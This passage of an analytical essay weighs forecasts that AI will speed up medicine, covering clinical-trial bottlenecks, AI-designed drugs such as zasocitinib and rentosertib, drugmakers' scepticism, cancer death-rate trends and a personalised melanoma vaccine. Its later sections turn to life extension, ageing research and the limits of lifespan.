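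Patients with a deadly cancer may accept that uncertainty, but healthy people offered a pill to prevent illness should not. Some harms also appear only after years of use. A sufficiently good AI might predict them, but confirming that a drug doesn't cause them would still take years.

More drug candidates would also mean more competition for trial patients. If AI research teams produced ten times as many drugs worth testing, developers would need about ten times as many volunteers, unless each trial became smaller. Jorge Conde, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, told Fick and Erman that enrolment is a "leaky funnel", because people drop out at every stage. AI can find suitable patients and help them schedule visits, but many rare diseases have few patients.

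Manufacturing also causes delays. Even if computers design the process, a company still has to build the factory. It also has to show that each batch matches the last and that the drug stays stable in storage.

### Reforms and simulated patients

Some of the delay comes from rules that governments could change. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and the sponsor only has to notify the national regulator, which can still stop an unsafe study. In the United States, a phase 1 trial normally needs an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as well as ethics approval. Teslo says that Australian sites can start giving drugs about twice as fast, though her evidence is informal interviews with industry leaders. She wants the United States to copy this system because AI needs more data from people, and small early trials are the quickest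 way to get it.

Surrogate endpoints could save more time. These are quick measurements used in place of the outcome that matters, such as bone density in place of fractures. Regulators first need evidence that the surrogate predicts the real outcome. For bone density this took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow, opaque process rather than difficult science. AI could combine the data quickly, but only if the companies that hold it agree to share it. A bad surrogate is worse than none, because a drug can improve the surrogate without helping patients.

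The length of trials affects which diseases get treatments. Teslo cites a 2015 study in which 92% of FDA approvals for blood cancers relied on surrogate endpoints, which can be measured sooner than survival, compared with only about half for solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. If AI makes discovery cheap but trials stay slow, companies may develop most new drugs for diseases where trials are quick, and neglect those where they take longer, such as ageing.

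Amodei suggests that simulating patients might reduce the number of rounds of human testing, and Bristol Myers Squibb already uses simulations based on its trial data to decide which molecules should progress. A simulation could also replace the untreated half of a trial. If it predicted the death rate of untreated patients perfectly, a trial of a drug that cuts deaths by 20% would need about 160 deaths instead of 630. But if it overestimated that rate by 25%, a useless drug would appear to cut deaths by the same 20%. Random assignment protects against this error because the treated and untreated patients come from the same hospitals in the same years.

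Simulating how patients respond to a new drug is harder still. Most AI systems for drug development learn mainly from data on cells and animals, and there is no human data on a drug that nobody has taken. Simulations are least reliable for the most original drugs, which AGI is supposed to provide.

### AI-designed drugs so far

By November 2026, the FDA had not approved any AI-designed drugs. In March, researchers counted 129 AI-enabled drugs in human trials, up from about 117 eight months earlier, and most were in early stages. Waqas Haque, an oncology fellow who helped compile the list, told Reuters that he expects a sharp rise within three years. He doesn't know whether these drugs will succeed more often than others, and he doesn't expect regulators to approve them sooner.

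Zasocitinib is probably the closest to approval. It is a daily pill for psoriasis that the Japanese company Takeda bought for $4 billion. In two phase 3 trials, 61.3% and 51.9% of patients taking it had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks, against 5% and 4% on placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026). The figures for apremilast, an existing drug, were 16.8% and 15.9%. Takeda says the FDA has accepted its application for priority review, with a decision due in the first quarter of 2027.

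*Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* (BioSpace) reports that zasocitinib also completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients in a third trial, over 2.5 times the rate for Sotyktu. Sotyktu, from Bristol Myers Squibb, was already on the market and blocks the same protein, TYK2. So AI may have helped make a better molecule, which is valuable, but it did not discover a new way to treat psoriasis.

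Rentosertib better fits the label "AI-designed". Its maker, Insilico Medicine, used one AI system to find a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, and another to suggest molecules. The target, a protein called TNIK, had never been linked to fibrosis, according to the trial's lead investigator. But human chemists then made and tested the shortlisted molecules, according to Hindustan Times. Chemists have also used computers to design drugs for decades, and there is no agreed point at which this becomes AI design. Developers have an incentive to use the label loosely because investors like it.

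In a phase 2a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. This is promising because lung function normally declines in this disease. But the patients were divided among several groups, so each average is based on few people, and 12 weeks is short for a disease that lasts for years.

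The phase 3 trial of rentosertib should settle the matter. It will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks (Insilico Medicine, *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026). The first patient received a dose in September 2026, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions" (Insilico Medicine, 2026).

Insilico says it found the candidate in 18 months instead of the usual four and a half years. It began the work in 2019, so if the drug is approved in 2029 or 2030, development will still have taken ten or eleven years, which is at the quick end of the normal range.

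### The drugmakers' objections

In November 2026, the heads of several drug companies said publicly that they did not believe AI would soon cure most diseases. *Drug CEOs Balk at AI Hype on New Drugs* (Johnson) reports that Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called a technology executive's claim that AI would cure 90% of human disease within seven years "complete BS". Leiden said AI "just doesn't work by itself". Vertex had let about 50 AI companies work with its data on 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug.

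Others were gentler. Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, wrote that Amodei's forecast would be amazing if it came true, but that this was unlikely. According to Kalinic, he thinks most of biology is still unmapped and described "randomized human proof" as the slowest part. Pascal Soriot of AstraZeneca called the idea that AI will cure cancer "maybe a little bit of a jump". Newmoney reports that George Yancopoulos, Regeneron's chief scientific officer, does not expect AI to arrive miraculously and cut development from 15 years to five.

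These executives do see value in AI. In April Soriot had said that AI was "delivering real, measurable impact today" at AstraZeneca, and Leiden considers it a useful co-pilot for scientists. A person can consistently believe both that AI halves the time needed to find a molecule and that it will not cure cancer in ten years.

Drug companies also have reasons to play down what AI companies can do alone. Anthropic runs its own laboratory and has bought several biotech start-ups, including a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. OpenAI bought an AI drug-discovery company in October. Isomorphic Labs has raised $5 billion, works with drugmakers and is also developing its own drugs, according to The Business Times' *AI's billions and slick pledges heap pressure on pharma veterans*. GSK's chief scientific officer told Reuters that he regards Anthropic as another competitor. Drug companies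 want investors to believe that their data and experience are hard to replace, just as Anthropic wanted investors to believe that AI would bring extraordinary advances. Novo Nordisk and Sanofi refuse to let AI laboratories train on their proprietary data, which suggests that they do think it is valuable.

Vertex's test is more informative than a general opinion, but Leiden did not say when it took place, what the AI companies could do besides analysing the data, or what counted as a working drug. If he meant an approved medicine, no recent AI tool could have passed, because approval takes a decade. It would also help to know how many working drugs human scientists would have found with the same data and no further experiments, since the answer might be none.

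The test is therefore reasonable evidence against the promise some companies make to find drugs from data analysis alone, but it is weak evidence about AGI, which could notice what the data lacked, order new experiments and revise its ideas when they failed. Ricks's objection applies to AGI much more directly, because somebody still has to give even a very good drug to patients and wait for the results.

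## Cancer

People who promise to cure cancer can mean very different things. The most modest promise is a remedy for one type. Amodei says that CAR-T therapy, in which a laboratory reprogrammes a patient's immune cells to attack the cancer, has already largely cured some kinds of leukaemia. A more ambitious promise is long survival for most patients. The US energy secretary, Chris Wright, seemed to mean this when he said that new AI supercomputers could help turn most cancers into "manageable conditions" within five to eight years (Fortune, 2025). Amodei goes furthest and thinks that cancer deaths and new cases could both fall by 95% or more.

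About 70% of Americans with cancer now live at least five years after diagnosis, up from half in the mid-1970s (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). For cancers that had already spread to distant parts of the body, the figure has doubled from 17% to 35% (Click2Houston, 2026). But survival has hardly improved for some cancers, such as oesophageal cancer, where the five-year rate rose from 20% in 2011 to 21.9% in 2025, according to *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (Javorsky, 2026). Emilia Javorsky is a physician at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

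Five-year survival can also rise without anyone living longer. If a tumour will kill someone in 2030 whatever doctors do, finding it in 2024 instead of 2027 means the patient survives six years after diagnosis instead of three. Death rates don't have this flaw, so they are a better measure of medicine's progress against cancer.

### Why tumours come back

The AI news site Transformer points out that "cancer" refers to more than 200 diseases. They affect different cells and organs, so a single cure is unlikely. The cells within one tumour also differ because they pick up different mutations as they divide, so a drug may kill nearly all of them but spare a few.

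Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, which is roughly a cubic centimetre, and one cell in a million happens to have a mutation that protects it from drug A. Resistance to drug B is equally rare and independent of resistance to A. Then:

- drug A alone leaves 10⁹ × 10⁻⁶ = 1,000 cells alive
- A and B together leave 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.001 cells on average, or a one in 1,000 chance that a single cell survives

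No scan can find 1,000 cells, so after drug A alone the patient seems cancer-free. But if the surviving cells double every month, they will number a billion again in 20 months. The new tumour consists almost entirely of resistant cells, so drug A no longer works.

Doctors therefore often combine drugs, though real combinations work less well than this example. Sometimes one mutation protects a cell from both drugs. If one in 100 of the cells that resist A also resists B, ten cells survive instead of none. Side effects also add up, which limits how many drugs a patient can take at once. Besides resistance, Cancer Research Institute's *Noodling the Impact of AI on the Immunotherapy Landscape* (2026) mentions the problems of therapies that never hit the right target and tumours that lack the right biomarker.

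An AI research team could help choose drug combinations, since 500 drugs make 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three, far more than anyone could test in patients. To choose well, it would need to know how tumours change during treatment. This is hard to observe because a biopsy samples only a few cells, and measuring what is inside a cell kills it, so each cell can be measured at only one moment.

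### The forecast of a 95% fall

Amodei says we are "on track" to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, because death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for the last few decades. The American Cancer Society (2026) reports a slower decline. The US death rate fell by 34% between its peak in 1991 and 2023, which works out at about 1.3% a year.

| Fall in death rate each year | Total after 50 years | Total after 100 years | Time to reach 95% |
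|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 148 years |
| 1.3% | 48% | 73% | about 230 years |

A century of progress at 2% a year would eliminate most cancer deaths, but not 95% of them. The compressed 21st century is supposed to deliver 50 to 100 years of progress, which at that rate would cut deaths by 64% to 87%. Reaching 95% in ten years would require progress about 15 times as fast as Amodei's 2% trend, which is more than the tenfold speed-up he predicts for major discoveries. About 626,000 Americans will die of cancer in 2026. An 87% fall would leave about 83,000 deaths a year, while a 95% fall would leave about 31,000.

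Cancer death rates need not keep falling by a steady percentage, and a great discovery could make them fall faster. But new cases show no comparable decline, and many common cancers, including breast, prostate and pancreatic cancer, are becoming more frequent in the US. Better treatment can't prevent new cases, because it helps only people who already have cancer.

*Cancer Statistics 2026* (Siegel, 2026) estimates that the US has averted 4.8 million cancer deaths since 1991, largely through less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Less smoking alone has prevented more than 3 million US deaths since 1975, according to Slashdot's *Cancer Death Rates Fall One-Third in US Since 1990s*, which summarises an article in The Economist. The estimates cover different periods, so we can't divide one by the other, but the decline in smoking clearly accounts for a large share of the averted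 deaths.

European figures also suggest that treatment explains only part of the fall in cancer death rates. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* estimates that the European Union avoided almost 5 million cancer deaths between 1989 and 2021. Stomach cancer made up about a third of these and lung cancer in men nearly a quarter. Over the same period, lung cancer killed 622,000 more women than it would have at 1988 rates. Changes in who smoked probably explain much of the difference between men and women.

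More researchers could speed up the search for treatments and better screening tests, but they could do far less about smoking, because scientists have known for decades that it causes cancer. If research drives only half of a 2% annual decline in cancer death rates, and AI makes that half ten times as fast, the rates would fall by about 11% a year, or 69% in ten years.

### A vaccine for each patient

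The best recent evidence for fitting treatment to each tumour comes from Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine, intismeran autogene. After surgeons remove a patient's tumour, the companies sequence it and look for neoantigens, abnormal proteins that only that patient's cancer makes. They produce mRNA with instructions for up to 34 of them. The patient's cells make these proteins from the mRNA, and the immune system learns to attack any remaining cancer cells. Aiming at many targets might also make resistance less likely, for the same reason that combining drugs does.

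In the phase 3 trial, 757 patients received the vaccine together with pembrolizumab, an existing immune therapy, and 380 received pembrolizumab with a placebo. All had undergone surgery for melanoma with a high risk of returning. Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, gives the main results after a median of about two years:

| Result | Vaccine and pembrolizumab | Pembrolizumab alone |
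|---|---|---|
| Alive without recurrence at two years | 82.2% | 70.0% |
| Alive without distant spread at two years | 88.5% | 80.2% |
| Serious side effects from treatment (grade 3 to 5) | 14.2% | 13.4% |

The vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42% (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). About one in eight recipients avoided a recurrence or death within two years because of it. The benefit appeared only after the first six months, roughly when the injections ended. This makes sense if the immune system needs time to respond.

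The trial has not yet found a significant difference in overall survival, according to Europa Press' *Una vacuna personalizada contra el melanoma combinada con inmunoterapia reduce el riesgo* (2026), though it is early to expect one. BioSpace's *ESMO 2026* (2026) wrongly reports that 82.2% of vaccinated patients were alive after two years; that figure counts only those alive without recurrence. An earlier, smaller trial suggests that the benefit lasts. After five years, 68.8% of its vaccinated patients were alive without recurrence, compared with 49.1% of unvaccinated patients, according to Consultant360's *Intismeran Plus Pembrolizumab Shows Durable 5-Year Benefit in High-Risk Resected Melanoma* (2026).

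People disagree about how much credit AI deserves. Jane Healy, who heads early cancer drug development at Merck, told BioSpace that the vaccine combined several advances, including AI and machine learning, genome science and mRNA technology. Transformer agrees that the developers used machine learning, but calls it "a huge stretch" to say that AI discovered the vaccine. It says human trials began in September 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The trial must have started by 2021 to have five-year results in 2026, but the earlier date strengthens Transformer's argument. The AI involved was narrow, and human researchers had already chosen the approach.

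AI could help more by picking better neoantigens or making personal treatments cheaper. Amodei says that fitting treatment to each cancer's genome is already possible but takes a great deal of time and expertise, which AI should be able to supply. The financial firm RBC Capital Markets questions whether the vaccine is worth its price, because giving immune therapy before surgery may work about as well for less money. It is also uncertain whether the vaccine will work in other cancers. AI cannot predict this, and Merck and Moderna are running nine phase 2 and phase 3 trials to find out.

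### Finding cancer earlier

Even perfect use of existing screening tests would not prevent most cancer deaths. *Shooting for the Moon*, a modelling study of Canada, estimates that perfect use would reduce deaths from cervical cancer by 36%, colorectal cancer by 22%, breast cancer by 19% and lung cancer by 3%. A 95% fall in cancer deaths would therefore need much better tests, tests for cancers that have none today, or both.

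AI already helps to read breast scans. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. The software estimated the risk of cancer in each scan and marked suspicious areas, so most scans needed one radiologist instead of the usual two. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 without it, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings, which are a better sign of what radiologists missed, were 12% less common in the AI group, but chance could explain that difference. The trial did not show that AI prevents deaths.

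Blood tests that check for many cancers at once might help detect types that have no screening test. Javorsky wants health systems to expand their use, but the evidence is mixed so far. Researchers in England ran one such test, Galleri, on blood from half of about 142,000 trial volunteers. Galleri uses machine learning to recognise patterns in DNA fragments. In 2026, the trial missed its main goal of significantly reducing the number of cancers found at stage III or IV, when they are hardest to treat.

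An AI research team could look for better signals of cancer in the blood, but it would need the right samples. The most useful come from people who were healthy when they gave blood and developed cancer years later. Javorsky praises UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years, as a model for collecting such data. Assembling a new collection takes years, even though an AI can analyse one in days.

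More people could also use existing screening tests. *Estimated US Cancer Deaths Prevented* projects that raising the use of recommended screening by ten percentage points would prevent 283 deaths from colorectal cancer and 226 from lung cancer over the lifetimes of 100,000 eligible people. Raising screening rates requires clinics, reminders and insurance more than discoveries.

### Preventing cancer

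Prevention, with no significant help from AI, has come close to a 95% reduction in one cancer, at least among young women. In 2008 Britain began vaccinating teenage girls against HPV, the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. Within 15 years, rates of the disease among women in their 20s had fallen by 90%. This figure comes from a national programme, not a randomised trial, but the fall is too large to be a coincidence.

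Most cancers don't have a single cause that a vaccine can block, so this success will be hard to repeat. Amodei is particularly excited about drugs that would attack cancers very early and stop them from growing. An AI research team might well design some, but testing them would be slow. If one healthy person in 1,000 develops a certain cancer each year, a trial of a drug that halves the risk would need to follow about 17,000 people for five years.

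Sometimes the best prevention needs no new science. In the American model of lung screening, the number of lung cancer deaths prevented rises from 226 to 309 if 15% of the smokers who start screening are persuaded to quit smoking.

### Two earlier promises

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which began the "war on cancer". Many people hoped that enough money would produce a cure within a few years, but the US cancer death rate kept rising for another two decades, partly because of smoking and partly because scientists knew too little about why cells become cancerous. They had not yet identified any of the mutated human genes that drive tumours. The research eventually led to better treatments, so people had mainly misjudged how long progress would take. An AI research team would start with far more knowledge than scientists had in 1971, though we don't know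 how much is still missing.

IBM later sold Watson for Oncology, an AI system that recommended treatments for individual patients. Javorsky includes Watson in a list of grand claims in healthcare that led to "underwhelming results", and thinks such projects failed because technology companies misunderstood what holds medicine back. Watson for Oncology was also limited to choosing among existing treatments, so even a perfect version could not have cured a cancer that had no effective treatment. An AI that does research doesn't have this limit.

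### Is intelligence what is missing?

Javorsky argues mainly that cancer research suffers less from a shortage of intelligence than from poor data, bad incentives and slow institutions. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, she says that there are already more scientists than laboratories can support. If so, a million AI researchers would mostly be waiting for laboratory space. She also points out that the US has no national collection of cancer data that links genetics and scans in a form scientists can readily use. Hospitals designed their electronic records for billing, so an AI trained on them may learn little biology.

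Her best example of bad incentives is the cancer drug tanespimycin. It was difficult to make and its patent was about to expire, so further investment became hard to justify financially.

Some of her evidence is weaker. She cites estimates that the doubling time of medical knowledge fell from 50 years in the 1950s to 73 days by 2020, without a matching rise in new drugs. But these estimates mostly count publications, and having more papers than people have time to read may be a reason to want more intelligence. She also calls cancer mortality "largely flat", although the age-adjusted US rate has fallen by a third since 1991.

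She compares the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget with the $540 billion that she says investors would spend on building superintelligence in 2026. But most of the investors' money would not go to cancer research if AI companies didn't get it.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, agrees with much of this, and writes in *F Cancer* that even perfect AI would be only part of what is needed to beat the disease. But he thinks Javorsky underestimates how much the right algorithm matters and how far away it is. In his view, beating cancer will take both reform and AI that reasons much better about chemistry, physics and biology. He agrees with Amodei that medicine needs such AI, but disagrees about how soon it will arrive.

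Amodei addresses the point about data in his essay. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and invents new ways to measure things as well as analysing data, whereas he says sceptics picture AI only as a tool for analysing the data scientists already have. Such an AI could collect the missing data, though it would need laboratories, patients and time. He also expects AI to help improve the clinical trial system.

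How well this reply works depends on the obstacle. Javorsky's summary lists ten, of which about four are research problems: measuring what healthy bodies look like, finding better surrogate endpoints, building better laboratory models and cleaning up scientific data. A capable AI could help a great deal with all four. Most of the others involve how governments and insurers pay for drugs, fund science and regulate medicines. An AI could draft reforms, but Javorsky has already drafted many, and they still need the agreement of people with the power to adopt them.

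American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration, according to an estimate in The Biologist's *AI won’t fix a broken system*. If AI did all of that work, they would have about 80% more time for research. But if AI also makes grant applications easy to write, funders may receive far more of them and reject a larger share.

AI could sometimes weaken a bad incentive without any reform. CAR-T therapy costs more than $400,000, partly because a laboratory has to prepare it separately for each patient. Javorsky herself suggests that AI could help find cheaper ways of making it. If the price fell far enough, insurers would have much less reason to refuse it.

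## Life extension

If nobody died of cancer, people would live only about three years longer on average. Gandjour (2021), in *The price of curing cancer*, estimates a gain of 3.25 years for a baby born in Germany, and cites estimates of 3.6 years for Dutch girls, 4.1 for Dutch boys and 2 to 3 for American babies. The gain is small because most people who die of cancer are old, and if they were cured they may soon die of something else, such as a heart attack.

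The three years are a gain in life expectancy, the average age at which people would die if today's death rates never changed. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone reaches, and the record is Jeanne Calment's 122 years. Between 1990 and 2019, life expectancy rose in the countries where people live longest, but maximum lifespan did not, according to *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2024). Healthspan, the number of years a person spends in good health, can lag behind both. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) argues that treating diseases one at a time keeps people alive while they are ill, whereas slowing ageing would postpone all the diseases of old age.

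### Why 150 is so far away

An adult's risk of dying rises exponentially with age, a pattern called the Gompertz law. Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, say that the risk doubles every seven years, and eight is another common estimate. If the doubling time is d years, then cutting death rates at every age to a fraction s of their present level makes everyone's risk equal to that of a person

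d × log₂(1/s)

years younger. Life expectancy rises by nearly the same number of years.

Batin and colleagues also give the share of American deaths due to each main cause, so we can estimate what a cure for each would add:

| Change in death rates at every age | Years gained if risk doubles every 7 years | Years gained if it doubles every 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No cancer (22.5% of deaths) | 2.6 | 2.9 |
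| No cancer, heart disease, stroke, chronic lung disease or Alzheimer's (59.9%) | 9.2 | 10.5 |
| Halved | 7 | 8 |
| Divided by 430 | 61 | 70 |
| Divided by 1,000 | 70 | 80 |

The estimate for cancer is close to the published ones, even though the formula assumes that cancer causes the same share of deaths at every age. If cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's were all eliminated, as Amodei told investors they would be, American life expectancy would rise by about seven years. Raising life expectancy from 80 to 150 would mean preventing at least 99.7% of the deaths that now occur at each age. A 100-year-old would need to have about the same risk of dying as a 30-year-old has now. Curing diseases separately could not plausibly achieve this, so a life expectancy of 150 requires slowing or reversing ageing.

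Even slowing it might not be enough for people who are already old. Suppose that 1% of 60-year-olds die each year and that the risk doubles every seven years. A drug that halves the speed of ageing makes the risk double every 14 years instead. This table shows the average age at death for people who are alive when treatment begins:

| Treatment begins at | No treatment | Ageing at half speed | No further ageing |
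|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 78 | 112 | about 1,980 |
| 60 | 80 | 90 | 160 |

The enormous figure for 30-year-olds assumes that their yearly risk of death stays at about one in 2,000 forever, with no wars or other catastrophes. Batin and colleagues use the even lower risk of a ten-year-old American girl, 0.0084% a year, and calculate a life expectancy of 5,925 years. The correct result is 1 ÷ 0.000084, or nearly 12,000 years, about twice theirs, but they are still right that ageing accounts for most deaths. Even a drug that halved the speed of ageing would add only ten years for a 60-year-old. Reaching 150 on average would require stopping ageing almost completely or making the body younger.

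### Amodei's case for 150

Amodei lists a doubling of the human lifespan among the possible results of the compressed 21st century. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century, so he considers another doubling, to 150, "on trend".

Most of the earlier rise in life expectancy came from fewer early deaths. In Switzerland, life expectancy rose by an average of 0.52 years with each year of birth between the people born in 1900 and those born in 1938. Lower death rates up to the age of 40 contributed 0.37 years of this, or about 70%, including 0.24 years from lower death rates before the age of five (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025, *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*). Few people in rich countries now die young, so this gain can't be repeated. Preventing every death before the age of 50 would add only 1 to 1.5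 years to life expectancy in ten long-lived populations, according to a study described by Peter Attia, a doctor who writes about longevity.

Amodei knows that slowing ageing is different from saving children, but he replies in a footnote that smooth trends in complicated things always combine very different causes, so human scientists would probably have found some way to continue this one. He has a point, since better treatment of older people took over when the gains from sanitation and childhood medicine began to run out. But life expectancy rose by 35 years in the 20th century, and another 35 would take it from 75 to 110, not 150. To get 150, Amodei has to assume that it doubles every century, whereas the historical trend looks more like a steady gain of years. Women's life expectancy in whichever country had the highest rose by about three months a year for 160 years, or 25 years a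 century.

He put the argument more carefully at Davos in January 2025, saying that if you believe doubling the lifespan would take 100 years, and AI can do a century of biology in 5 to 10 years, then AI might double it in that time (PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*). The argument is valid, but it depends mostly on the first premise, that a century of ordinary research would double the lifespan. If that research would raise life expectancy only to 95, then compressing it would get us to 95 sooner.

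His evidence from animals is more relevant, because it concerns ageing itself. He says that some drugs extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50% with few ill effects. The same increase would raise a human life expectancy of 80 to between 100 and 120. Batin and colleagues are less hopeful. They write that most life-extending drugs lengthen a mouse's life by only 10% to 15%, and guess that the same drugs would add about 5% in people, or four years, because longer lives are harder to extend. Caution is sensible because large effects in simpler animals may not carry over to people. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* mentions that silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's life, but nobody has found a gene with a comparable effect in humans.

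Combining drugs might help. If each drug added 5% to life expectancy and the effects multiplied, 13 drugs would raise it from 80 to 151 years. But drugs can interfere with each other, and as with cancer drugs, there are far too many combinations to test them all. Even with a single dose of each, 20 drugs can be combined in more than a million ways. An AI research team could learn from each round of results and test only the most promising combinations, which is one of the better reasons to expect AI to help.

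Amodei also argues that humans are "manifestly not at some theoretical upper limit", because some turtles live for 200 years. Turtles show that a vertebrate can live that long, but they are cold-blooded and differ from us in many other ways. We don't know which of these differences matter or whether doctors could introduce them into an adult human.

### The argument about a ceiling

S. Jay Olshansky, an epidemiologist at the University of Illinois Chicago, has argued since 1990 that life expectancy is approaching a ceiling of about 85. In 2024 he and three colleagues published *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century*, which covered the eight countries with the longest life expectancy, plus Hong Kong and the United States. Life expectancy in the longest-lived populations had risen by an average of only six and a half years since 1990, according to the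 University of Illinois Chicago's *Despite medical advances, life expectancy gains are slowing*. Olshansky's group defined "radical life extension" as gains of about 0.3 years per calendar year, which some researchers had expected to continue.

At current death rates, 5.1% of girls and 1.8% of boys in these populations would live to 100. The group thought it would be optimistic to expect more than 15% of women and 5% of men to do so this century in most countries, unless someone develops drugs that slow ageing. They also calculated that death rates at every age would have to fall by 9.5% to raise men's life expectancy from 82 to 83, and by 20.3% to raise women's from 88 to 89 (Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed with major gains implausible* (2024)). The figure for men almost exactly matches the 9.4% that the Gompertz law implies if death rates double with every seven years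 of age. The figure for women is more than twice as high, so the formula may overestimate how much lower death rates would extend the lives of people who already live longest.

*Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?*, on a website that campaigns for longer lives, collected researchers' replies to a paper on life expectancy. Aubrey de Grey, who runs a foundation that aims to defeat ageing, accepted the paper's data but called it "appalling" because of its title. He thinks the paper shows that life expectancy will rise by more than another decade only if medicine makes breakthroughs against ageing, and that it gives no reason to think such breakthroughs implausible.

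His reasoning is sound, because death rates from 1990 to 2019 come from a period when doctors treated diseases separately. We can learn little from them about what a drug against ageing would do or how soon one might arrive. Olshansky partly agrees, since he calls the limit "a glass ceiling, not a brick wall" and wants more research on ageing. But Olshansky's data count against Amodei's argument from the trend, which assumes that progress was still continuing at its old pace when AI arrived.

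Steven Austad, a biologist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, bet Olshansky in 2000 that the first person to live to 150 had already been born. Austad thinks the 2024 paper changes nothing, because both men agreed from the start that he could win only with a breakthrough in the biology of ageing, probably by about 2050.

Other demographers disagree about how much progress has slowed. Andrade and colleagues used six methods to forecast life expectancy for people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. In the leading countries, life expectancy had risen by 0.46 years per year of birth for people born from 1900 to 1938. All six methods predicted gains 37% to 52% smaller for people born later. When the researchers assumed that future death rates would fall twice as fast as forecast, the gain in Switzerland was 0.32 years per year of birth, compared with 0.52 for people born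 from 1900 to 1938. They did not test an acceleration close to tenfold.

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, give more cause for optimism. They studied 450 regions of Western Europe from 1992 to 2019. Average annual gains in life expectancy fell by about half, but the regions with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about 2.5 months a year for men and 1.5 for women. The slowdown was closely linked to deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, which became more common in large parts of Germany and France. If a biological ceiling were the main cause, we would expect progress to slow first where people already live longest.

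Some gains in life expectancy need no new biology. In 2014 the richest 1% of American men lived almost 15 years longer than the poorest 1%, and the gap for women was 10 years. These gaps are several times what a cure for cancer would add to life expectancy. Money and medical care can't explain the whole difference, because poor health also makes people poor.

### Escape velocity

De Grey's best-known idea is that people alive today might not have to wait for a complete cure for ageing, because if treatments improve fast enough, each one could keep a person alive until the next. His 2004 essay *Escape Velocity* discusses a radio debate in which the biologist David Sinclair said that medicine could lengthen life only modestly, perhaps by 30%. The bioethicist Leon Kass replied that modest success in science often leads to much more, and de Grey agreed with Kass.

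Batin and colleagues define longevity escape velocity as the point at which average life expectancy begins to rise by more than a year each year. A particular person's prospects depend on the gain at their own age. A 70-year-old who can expect to live 15 more years will normally expect a little over 14 a year later. At escape velocity, progress during that year makes up the difference, so the expected time left never shrinks.

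In the record-holding European regions, life expectancy would have to rise about five times as fast for men and eight times as fast for women to gain a year every year. A tenfold speed-up would therefore be enough if it applied fully to death rates. This is perhaps the most favourable calculation for Amodei's view, but a tenfold rise in discoveries would not necessarily increase yearly gains tenfold.

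Under the Gompertz law, a person's risk of dying rises by about 10% a year. To cancel this out, death rates at every age would have to keep falling by 9.4% a year. Even then, people would not be immortal. If their risk stayed at 1% a year, they would live another 100 years on average, and half would die within 69 years.

Batin and colleagues suggest that AI could outpace aging because, by one estimate they cite, AI progress doubled every year, while a person's risk of death doubles only every seven years. But these rates measure different things, so a model could double its score on speech understanding without halving anyone's risk of a stroke.

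### Proving that a drug slows ageing

A trial that measures lifespan directly can take decades. Amodei concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years and not yet know it. For example, a 60-year-old who took an effective drug in 2036 and lived to 150 would not die until 2126.

Researchers could get some evidence much sooner by comparing death rates. The drug that halves the speed of ageing from age 60 would do almost nothing at first, and after three years it would have reduced the risk of death by only 14%. Using the same formula as for cancer trials, a five-year trial would need about 35,000 people to detect the benefit. A ten-year trial would need only about 3,700, because the effect would have longer to build up and more people would die. The drug would do far more good if people started taking it at 30, but deaths are rare at that age, so a ten-year trial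 would need about 67,000 people.

A ten-year trial would take up the whole of the compressed 21st century, so researchers would have time for only one attempt. Amodei therefore thinks ageing research may most need a reliable biomarker, a measurement that shows how far a person has aged. If using it as a surrogate endpoint let a one-year trial show whether a drug slows ageing, researchers could run ten rounds in the same decade and improve the drug each time.

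Ageing clocks are computer models that estimate a person's biological age from measurements of the body. Some use chemical marks on DNA, others use blood tests, and the company Gero trained a neural network on movement data from wearable devices. Developers can build a clock by training a model to predict people's actual ages, but a model that did this perfectly would be useless because it would give every 60-year-old the answer 60, however healthy they were. A useful clock has to predict how long people will live, and building one requires long-term health records like UK Biobank's.

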